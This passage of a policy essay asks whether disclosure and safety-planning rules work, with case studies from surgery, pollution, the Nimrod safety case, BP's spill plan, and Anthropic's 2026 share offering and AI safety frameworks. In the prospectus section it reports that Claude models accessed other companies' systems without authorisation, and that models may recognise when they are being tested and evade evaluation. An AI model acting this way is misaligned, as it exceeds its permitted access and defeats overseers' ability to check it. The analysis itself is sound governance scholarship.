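*Illustration 3.* Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy, with a 1% risk of dying, and 20 are very sick, with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away 15 of the very sick patients, the expected number of deaths falls to 1.3 among the remaining 85, or about 1.5%. The published rate nearly halves, although the surgeon's skill has not changed.

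The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) got around this problem by using national Medicare data on elderly patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had it. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on don't affect who has a heart attack.

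Providers in the two states did select healthier patients for surgery. One benefit, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may handle difficult cases better. But in their 2002 working paper, Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, patients received more treatment and had worse health, and the sickest did worst. They concluded that the report cards harmed patients and society "at least in the short run". Hospitals may have adapted later, and the study covers only elderly patients in those two states.

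A surgeon's published death rate can improve while the patients he turns away get sicker, so someone who had read only the report cards could easily have missed the harm. An AI developer has more freedom than a surgeon, because it chooses which dangers to test for, designs many of the tests and decides which results to publish.

### Toxic releases and the duty to plan

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell steeply, and the inventory is often cited as an example of disclosure that works. But the factories supply the figures themselves, and often estimate releases rather than measure them.

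*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported air emissions with concentrations measured by government pollution monitors. Reported emissions had dropped sharply, but the monitors did not always show a similar drop. This does not prove that factories misreported, because wind carries pollution away from a monitor, and the monitor may also pick up chemicals from traffic or from businesses too small to report. Still, anyone relying only on the factories' figures would have overestimated the improvement in at least some places.

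They also checked the figures with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers beginning with digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent figures rarely reproduce this pattern. If the monitor readings follow it and the factories' reports don't, the reports are suspect, though the test can't identify which factories got their figures wrong.

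The same inventory provides the evidence on planning rules, the closest parallel to AI safety plans. During the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to write pollution-prevention plans. A factory had to review its use of toxic chemicals, then set its own goals and procedures for using or releasing less, much as an AI developer in California sets its own capability thresholds.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Reported releases fell by roughly 30% more at the factories that had to plan. The difference was no longer detectable after about six years.

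A temporary effect makes sense if planning mainly uncovers cheap improvements that managers had overlooked. A factory that has never counted its solvents may find a leaking tank or a wasteful cleaning step in the first year, but by the seventh year the easy savings are gone and staff may be updating the plan as a formality. The oldest AI safety plan is about three years old, so a similar decline might not be visible yet.

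The 30% figure has two weaknesses. States that passed planning laws may have had more environmentally minded voters and regulators, who could have pushed factories to cut pollution anyway. Factories also report their own releases, in the same inventory whose accuracy de Marchi and Hamilton questioned. A factory that has just studied its chemicals may change its estimate even if its actual releases stay the same. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

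Some planning rules deal with accidents rather than routine pollution. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme whose members must assess their accident risks and write emergency plans. Release figures are a poor measure of an emergency plan's quality, because most factories never have the accident they planned for. Outsiders usually learn whether a plan was good only after a disaster.

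### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the lawyer who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire to a purely technical failure in which fuel leaked onto hot pipes.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show that its operators had identified, assessed and dealt with every potentially catastrophic hazard. An AI developer's risk report does a similar job. Military regulations had required safety cases since 2002. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the inquiry's summary, the manufacturer BAE Systems wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and a Ministry of Defence project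 team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review*, the inquiry's 2009 report, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the most serious dangers. BAE Systems had presented its share of the work as finished, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly, and the ministry's team accepted it.

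The inquiry traced the failure partly to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who assume this have little reason to look hard for evidence against it. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, and the inquiry thought this should have been a warning. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the report's finding that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss, which killed 14 people. The actual safety case may have made people feel safer than they were.

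Three organisations contributed to the safety case, including one hired specifically to give independent advice, but it was still unsound. This suggests that outside review alone may not fix AI safety plans. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations and set up a new military aviation regulator in April 2010, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", a name that would have reminded their writers to look for danger.

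### BP's oil spill plan

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began a spill that lasted almost three months. BP had a 582-page regional plan for oil spills and a further 52 pages for the site. According to a press release from the campaign group PEER, BP promised in the regional plan that within hours it would deploy enough people and equipment "to respond effectively to oil spills", including the worst case.

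Reporters soon found false information in the plan. It was dated 2009 but listed Peter Lutz, who had died in 2005, as a national wildlife expert. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* (2010) adds that the plan also listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals as sensitive wildlife, although none live anywhere near the Gulf. Several phone numbers for marine scientists were wrong, and those for two offices that rescue stranded animals no longer worked.

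The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency responsible for offshore drilling, had approved the plan. Mother Jones' *BP's Gulf Plan* (2010) treated the errors as evidence that agency officials paid no attention to what they approved. The officials could have discovered several mistakes with a few phone calls. Testing the central promise would have been much harder, because that required knowing how much oil a deep well could release and how much of it the equipment could recover at sea.

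The other large oil companies had similar plans. In June 2010, a congressional committee questioned five companies whose plans each ran to more than 500 pages and used the same reassuring language. Three of the plans listed Lutz and four discussed protecting walruses, according to a press account posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. All five companies had assured the government that they could handle spills much larger than the one then under way, and the agency had approved every plan. The similarity between the plans fits the theory of decoupling.

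Accident inquiries can prove that an approved plan was empty, but they can't show how common empty plans are. They examine plans only after an accident, so they miss careless plans that no accident followed and good plans that prevented one. The hearing on the oil companies is better evidence of this, because four of the five companies had not caused the spill and their plans were still much like BP's. But it covered one industry under one regulator, and the committee was looking for faults.

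### How far the results carry over

The table groups the results by whether the company that had to disclose or plan also reported the outcome, because the size of a measured effect means little unless readers know who measured it.

| Rule and study | Who measured the outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured or verified by others** | | | |
| Mine citations, Christensen and colleagues | Government inspectors | Down 11% | Listed and private owners may differ |
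| UK carbon reporting, Downar and colleagues | Companies, with accredited outside verifiers | Down 8% | Only 24 UK companies; emissions may have moved elsewhere |
| Restaurant grades, Jin and Leslie; Ho and colleagues | Hospitals, through admission records | Down 20% at first; no reliable effect on reanalysis | A regional salmonella outbreak distorted the comparison |
| Heart surgery report cards, Dranove and colleagues | Medicare, through patient records | Worse health, especially for sicker patients | Short period, two states |
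| **Reported by the company** | | | |
| Mine injuries, Christensen and colleagues | Mine operators, who risk prison for false reports | Down 13% | Same as for citations |
| Toxic-release reports, de Marchi and Hamilton | Factories, set against government monitors | Reported falls not always matched | Monitors also pick up other sources |
| State planning laws, Bennear | Factories | Down about 30% for about six years | No independent check on the outcome |

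When someone other than the company measured or verified the outcome, the clear improvements were about 10%. One celebrated improvement disappeared when researchers re-examined it, and one rule did harm. The largest improvement, 30%, comes from figures that factories reported themselves. A handful of studies from different industries can't prove that self-reporting inflates results, and planning rules may work better than disclosure rules. But the comparison with pollution monitors is a separate reason to discount the 30%. The mining study suggests that self-reported figures can be trusted in some conditions, because injuries fell about as much as citations did. Serious injuries are hard to hide, and lying about them is a crime.

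AI developers differ from these companies first in what they publish. Mine owners report citations that government inspectors wrote, and UK companies report tonnes of carbon dioxide, a unit that means the same thing for every company. A safety plan states what a developer intends to do, and the test results that follow have no common unit. The mining and carbon results are therefore better evidence for requiring developers to publish standard measurements than for requiring them to publish plans. The factories Bennear studied are a closer comparison for the plans themselves, though nobody checked the factories' figures.

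There are also very few developers to compare. Suppose researchers found six comparable developers, three with a binding plan and three without, and the three with plans were all safer than the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if plans did nothing, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. Real results would be less clear-cut. Downar and colleagues had 24 companies under the rule and still could not determine the size of the effect.

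They also needed ten years of data, which was possible because a steelworks changes slowly and a tonne of carbon dioxide was the same in 2018 as in 2009. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year, so ten years of data would cover dozens of products.

Measurement is the hardest problem, because developers mostly test their own models, and AI has no equivalent of mine inspectors or pollution monitors with decades of comparable records. Researchers also can't rely on counting disasters. Food poisoning puts people in hospital every year, yet outbreaks were too few and too large to show what effect restaurant grades had. The catastrophes that safety plans are meant to prevent should be far rarer, so a long run without one would be weak evidence that the plans work. Researchers would do better to track a frequent event, such as misuse attempts, and measure the share that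 get past a model's safeguards, provided that outsiders choose the attempts and repeat the same test on each new model.

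## What investors asked AI developers for and what they obtained

Investors can press an AI developer by voting at its annual meeting, refusing to buy its shares, or suing it for misleading them. In the mining study, investor pressure may have helped make mines safer. Investors in AI developers first relied mainly on shareholder proposals. In autumn 2026, some also tried to influence Anthropic before it sold shares to the public.

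### Shareholder proposals

A shareholder proposal is a request that investors vote on at a company's annual meeting. In the United States nearly all are advisory, so the board may ignore a proposal even if most investors support it, but directors who do so may lose votes when they stand for re-election. The table lists six prominent proposals about AI and the approximate support for each.

| Company and meeting | Sponsor | Request | Support |
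|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2022 | A group of shareholders | Review whether customers use its surveillance and image-recognition products to violate human rights | 40% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital, an investment firm | Report on the risks of false information made or spread with AI | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 38% |
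| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Same as at Microsoft | 18% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | AFL-CIO | Same as at Apple | 43% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group | Report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

None of the six asked a company to set capability thresholds or to explain when it would hold back a model. Arjuna Capital came closest, because it wanted each company to assess the harm from misinformation, describe its remedies and measure whether they worked. A safety plan does much the same, but for severe risks. The votes are therefore little evidence of how many investors want safety plans.

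Founders' voting power also makes the percentages hard to interpret. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If both opposed the 2024 proposal, its 18% support came from more than a third of all the other votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, backed an AI proposal at Alphabet in June 2026, but no proposal there can pass if both founders oppose it.

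The SEC has made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025, its staff withdrew guidance that had favoured proposals on broad social issues, so companies could again argue that an issue mattered too little to their business. In November 2025, the staff announced they would stop judging most of these disputes until the following autumn. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal only had to notify the SEC and state that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. An investor who disagreed could go to court, which costs far more than writing a proposal.

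Some of the reports that companies published after a vote would have appeared anyway. Microsoft promised an annual report on responsible AI in July 2023, when it made its voluntary commitments at the White House. It released the first one in May 2024, five months after the vote on Arjuna's proposal. The vote may still have influenced the report's contents.

### The letters about Anthropic's share offering

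Investors probably have more influence before a company sells its shares, because the company still needs their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, is dated October 26. Eleven days earlier, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, Levine urged the company to delay the offering until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that Anthropic should be equally prudent about when it sold its shares.

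The pension funds had more than $325 billion in assets but only about $7 million invested in Anthropic, or roughly $2 of every $100,000. They also couldn't easily bargain by refusing to buy shares, because the city tracks the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. A spokesperson for Levine's office told the news agency Agence France-Presse that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, according to Daily Sabah. A fund in that position has good reason to care about the company's safety for decades.

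SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, first asked Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering, then published a letter on November 10 urging caution. Morgan Stanley was one of the underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors. It made sense to approach an underwriter because underwriters can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, so they have to investigate the company. An underwriter is also paid only if the sale goes ahead. Morgan Stanley's fee was more than $110 million, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

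Six state financial officers also wrote to Anthropic. The investors' questions that autumn included how the company would cope with a delay of 6, 12 or 24 months, and who had authority to order a pause. These questions were more useful than a request to postpone the offering, because outsiders could hold the company to a precise answer.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Levine's letter. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, five weeks after Levine's letter and nine days after SOC Investment Group published its second letter.

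A larger group of investors had already tried to influence SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. In May 2026, Levine joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, in a letter objecting to SpaceX's reported plan to give its management unusual control. Together, the investors managed more than $1 trillion, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026). SpaceX went public the following month and raised $75 billion.

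### What a delay would cost

Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing power whether or not it uses it. On his blog, thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The Irish Times put the company's cash after the offering at about $230 billion.

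*Illustration 3.* Suppose Anthropic stopped releasing new models and, as a worst case, also earned nothing from its existing ones.

| Length of delay | Cloud payments due | Share of $230 billion in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $22 billion to $32 billion | 10% to 14% |
| 12 months | $45 billion to $64 billion | 20% to 28% |
| 24 months | $90 billion to $129 billion | 39% to 56% |

Even then, the company could cover two years of cloud payments and some of its other costs. A real pause would be cheaper at first because customers would keep paying for existing models. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi.

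The larger danger for Anthropic is that customers would move to a rival with a better model. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that in a draft prospectus the company attributed its revenue growth to new models and described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." Outsiders can't easily estimate how many customers would leave after a delay of 6 months or 24. Anthropic has the contracts and usage records to make a reasonable forecast, and investors could compare that forecast with what happened during a later delay.

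The share sale made a long pause easier to afford. Amodei made a similar point on the day of the listing, saying the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve "to do the right thing". But the company could equally spend the money on faster development.

### Who can order a pause

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which thezvi describes as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
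|---|---|---|
| A | Members of the public and other investors | The votes the founders don't hold on ordinary matters |
| N | Google, Amazon and other large corporate investors | None, but the shares become Class A when sold |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission | Elects directors who make up a majority of the board |
| F | The founders, who jointly control a single share | 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters |
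| E | Employees, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |

The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so all other shareholders combined can't outvote the founders. That percentage stays the same if Anthropic issues more Class A stock, though the arrangement will eventually expire. Buyers in the offering received about 8% of the company, based on its market value at the end of the first day.

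The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than the public, because a board can replace a chief executive who refuses to stop training a dangerous model. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. A pause is therefore most likely to come from Amodei and his co-founders, and investors who want one would have to persuade them.

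Founder control could still help safety. If the founders decided to delay a profitable model for a year, impatient shareholders couldn't vote them out. Founder control protects them from investors who want more caution as well as those who want less, so its effect on safety depends heavily on the founders' judgement.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by the company and the public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, but members of the public can't. To sue at a listed company, a shareholder or group must own 2% of the company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, which a large pension fund could afford.

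Such a case would be much harder to win than to bring. Courts generally accept how directors balance competing interests if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act absurdly. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic's governance terms give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A shareholder who sued over a release they considered reckless would probably lose if the directors had discussed the danger and chosen to go ahead.

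### Why the prospectus lists so many risks

Of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, 93 covered risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built or operated it without enough safeguards. It also warned that its models might improve too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

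Long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 explains much of their length. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

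Lawyers have good reason to add warnings and little reason to remove them. If a model later helps someone make a weapon, investors will find it hard to argue that Anthropic hid the danger. Courts are also less likely to find a forecast misleading if specific warnings accompany it. Adding a page of risks takes almost no effort, so the length of the risk list is poor evidence of how careful the company's engineers are.

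The list does not protect a company that presents a past event as a mere possibility. Alphabet discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, but then reported no material change in its risks. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. Anthropic warned investors that its models might gain access to other companies' systems. By the time it sold the shares, it had publicly reported four incidents in which Claude models did so without authorisation, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). If it had given that warning but kept the incidents secret, it would have risked a lawsuit.

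The argument that investors can improve safety is strongest here, because the sums at stake are so large.

*Illustration 4.* Suppose Anthropic had falsely stated in its prospectus that it ran a certain weapons test on every model before release, and the shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $63 when the truth emerged. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public. If every buyer still held the shares and could sue, their claims would total about $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause.

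In the earlier example, a $1 million fine couldn't deter a developer from skipping a test to gain $200 million. Even a 1% chance of losing $22.5 billion is an expected loss of $225 million, which would outweigh that gain. If a developer makes a precise claim about its tests in a prospectus, securities law could therefore deter it from skipping them far better than California's fine does.

However, the statements that journalists quoted from the filing gave investors little to enforce. Anthropic wrote that it believed frontier developers "must invest in safety and alignment" and that the market would reward reliable AI. Courts don't usually treat such opinions as false if the company held them honestly and did not leave out facts needed to keep them from being misleading. Anthropic also told investors candidly that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but that statement didn't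 commit it to anything.

Mowshowitz finds the prospectus similarly cautious about Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. In his reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Amodei sounded less conditional on the day of the listing, when he said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not name a test that would establish this confidence or anyone outside the company who would judge it.

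Executives can also be liable for misleading investors in a speech, but the investors would have to prove intent or recklessness, and a promise this general would be hard to prove false. Developers that expect lawsuits therefore have a reason to report past tests precisely and discuss future ones vaguely, so liability seems more likely to make their descriptions accurate than to make them promise more.

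### Demand for the shares

Investors could also make unsafe development more expensive. If enough of them refused to fund a careless developer, it would have to sell its shares for less or borrow at a higher rate, so better safeguards would pay for themselves. Anthropic's offering was a good test of this idea because the company had just published 93 pages of warnings and several investors had urged delay.

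Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It charged $83 and sold more shares than planned. The Irish Times reports that about half of the institutions that applied received no shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported totals of $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies.

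Anthropic itself sold 1.103 billion of the public shares, so pricing them $5 above the top of its range brought in about $5.5 billion more. It could have raised another $15.6 billion by charging the first day's closing price. If a pension fund had stayed away because of safety, the shares it would have bought would have gone to one of the many institutions that got fewer than they wanted, so a boycott would have had to be enormous to affect the price.

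This doesn't prove that investors ignored the danger. Some may have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic was safer than its rivals, and others might have paid more if the risks had been smaller. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* thought investors might demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term as they reassessed the risks of misuse, cyberattack and regulation. Any discount investors applied for safety risks was too small to stop Anthropic from charging more than it had asked for.

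The buyers in the private sale had even less reason to ask for a slowdown. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. All sell chips or computing power, and a developer that trains fewer models needs less of both. They also received Class N shares, which carry no vote while these buyers hold them.

Investors may have less leverage through future funding. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell new shares again for the foreseeable future, partly because listed companies can borrow more easily, according to The Irish Times. Lenders could exert some pressure instead. Credit analysts rate Anthropic's bonds BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi. If the company borrowed $100 billion, an extra percentage point of interest would cost it $1 billion a year. But lenders mainly want to be repaid, so they might charge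 more after a serious accident and also if a long pause cut the company's revenue.

The share price also gives the founders a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but a reason to avoid a delay that would disappoint the market as well. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion. Anthropic's training delay of November 30 came eleven days after trading began, so the listing did not prevent that delay.

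### Disclosure and changes in practice

The offering gave outsiders useful information. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that its models may recognise when staff are testing them, which creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. This affects every safety plan with capability thresholds, because a model that behaves differently under test may appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. In the draft, Anthropic also described safety work as "resource-intensive" but did not state how much it spent on it. Earlier that month it had published a partial figure: about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety.

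Writing a prospectus may also improve safety, because directors can be personally liable for what it contains. They have to ask staff about incidents, safeguards and failed tests, and some may demand repairs before they sign. Once a company is listed, its executives must certify its financial reports every quarter. Unlike mine owners' reports, Anthropic's need not include safety findings by government inspectors, so its executives can certify the accounts without knowing whether a misuse filter works.

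The Korea Times article proposes to close this gap with rules for overseeing and auditing critical AI safety controls, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That 2002 law requires managers to assess the controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and at many companies an independent auditor must check the assessment. Accountants can compare a company's records with bank statements and invoices, but developers and outside experts still disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Auditors could start with narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether its filters were switched on.

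None of this shows that investors caused a change in practice. Levine asked Anthropic to postpone its offering, but the company proceeded. Amodei's promise to pace development repeated a position he had taken in September, before Levine wrote. The commitment to embedded evaluators also came before the letter, and Microsoft promised an annual report before its shareholders voted. Investors may have achieved more in private meetings, where large shareholders often prefer to raise complaints. Board minutes or internal messages could show this, for example by recording that the company added a test because a fund had asked about it.

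Investors may soon have another opportunity, because OpenAI, which eight states have sued for allegedly concealing risks, will probably go public in 2027, according to CNA. They could ask OpenAI to state in its prospectus which tests it ran on each model released in the previous year, when it ran them, and which models it released despite a failed test. OpenAI could refuse, and strong demand for its shares would make refusing easier. If it agreed, investors could sue for damages under Section 11 if its answer were false, and staff preparing the next year's releases would know that investors might ask again.

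## What the plans say and how much an outsider can check

An investor, regulator or employee who wants to hold a developer to its safety plan has to start with the plan's wording. Researchers have graded these plans, and the grades show which subjects each company covers. The grades are less useful for judging whether anyone could catch a company breaking a promise, because that depends on details such as who runs a test and what the deadline is.

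### How researchers grade the texts

One of the first schemes for grading these plans came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, when only a few developers had published one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, including how credible a plan is and how far outsiders can scrutinise it, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Graders give the plan a mark on each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The paper suggests grading by survey, by audit or by the Delphi method, in which experts grade separately, read one another's reasons and then grade again.

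In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded the plans of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, named a capability level at which they would pause development, or described a systematic search for unidentified risks.

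A careful company could still score low, because AI developers have no record of past failures comparable to the one a nuclear operator uses to estimate how often a pump will fail. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring developer could have improved its plan considerably by borrowing from the others.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared the plans without scoring them. It found that they share many components, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting a release, and a procedure for updating the plan. But the same component can differ greatly between plans. For example, two companies may both set a condition for halting a release, but outsiders may be able to tell whether it has been met at only one of them.

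In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Coggins and colleagues examined whether OpenAI had demanded, requested, encouraged or merely allowed each action in its plan. They found that OpenAI requested evaluations of a small minority of AI risks and demanded none. It did not guarantee evaluators the resources, independence or time they would need. It allowed its chief executive to release models with dangerous abilities on his own authority, especially if other developers released such models. OpenAI requested that a board committee hold him accountable but did not demand it.

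Some of this criticism sets an impossible standard, because no company can guarantee that it will keep a voluntary promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also deliberately focuses on three areas of ability, so it was bound to leave out most of the risks in a broad catalogue. The distinction between a requirement and a recommendation is still useful, because safety staff can win a dispute more easily by citing a requirement.

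ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was kinder to the same text. The blog's author thought it better organised than the previous version and welcomed its coverage of misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, in models used inside the company. But the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both satisfy a requirement for a "robust" filter.

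Coggins and colleagues also called the framework materially "nothing more than a PDF file". Since January 2026, however, California has been able to fine a developer that breaks its published plan. In May 2026, OpenAI released a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic also keeps its compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of the two companies' most ambitious promises may therefore be outside the documents a court would examine.

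Readers of a score also need to know how often the graders agreed, and about which criteria.

*Illustration 5.* Suppose two graders check a plan against 65 criteria, and each decides that it meets ten. They agree on four that it meets and 49 that it doesn't, so they agree on 53 of the 65, or 82%. That figure makes the grading look more consistent than it is, because two graders who each picked ten criteria at random would agree on about 48. Of the 16 criteria that at least one grader said the plan met, both agreed on only four.

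When most marks are low, graders can agree often just because missing passages are easy to spot. They are more likely to disagree about vague passages, which are also the ones a company and its critics would argue about later.

A company can raise its score by writing more, without changing any of its tests. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic rewrote its plan within about three months of the study by Stelling and colleagues, so its score applies to an earlier version.

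### Five questions for a single clause

A reader can learn more about enforcement by asking five questions about one promise. Can outsiders see the event that triggers it? Who measures that event? Is there a deadline? What must the company publish? Who can waive the promise? The table applies these questions to clauses from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

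| Promise | Can outsiders see the trigger? | Who measures it | Deadline | What the company must publish | Who can waive it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, it is a date | Anyone | Six months | The report | The board, by publicly amending the policy | Passes |
| Anthropic will analyse an internal model that poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed | No | Anthropic | 30 days after it decides that the model qualifies | The analysis | Anthropic, by deciding that the model doesn't qualify | Mixed |
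| OpenAI will lower its safeguards in response to a rival's high-risk model only under certain conditions | Partly, since the release is public but the risk may not be | OpenAI | None | An acknowledgement of the change | OpenAI, which judges most of the conditions itself | Mixed |
| Anthropic will delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model | No | Anthropic | None | Nothing specific to the delay | Anthropic, once it no longer believes it has the lead | Fails |
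| Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | No | Google DeepMind | None | Nothing | Google DeepMind | Fails |

Outsiders can check Anthropic's promise about risk reports by comparing dates. The company released its first report alongside the new policy on February 24, 2026, and its second on August 14, just within the six-month limit. The August report covered the company's models up to July 15, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

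Anthropic had introduced the 30-day allowance only a week before that July date. Until version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a risk report had to cover every model available to the public on the day the report was published. The company said the extra time would help it make the reports more thorough, which is plausible for a 186-page document. A reader who checked the August report only against the current policy would conclude that Anthropic had complied, but would miss the recent rule change.

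The promise to delay development is much harder to check. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders don't know which models developers are about to finish, and Anthropic itself expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the condition is met. If it never delayed anything under this clause, the public could not tell whether it had broken the promise or the condition had never been met.

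The promise to analyse a risky internal model has a firm 30-day deadline, but the period starts with a decision that only the company sees. An employee who knew the date of that decision could prove a breach that nobody outside could detect. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These provisions make the deadline somewhat easier to enforce than its wording alone suggests.

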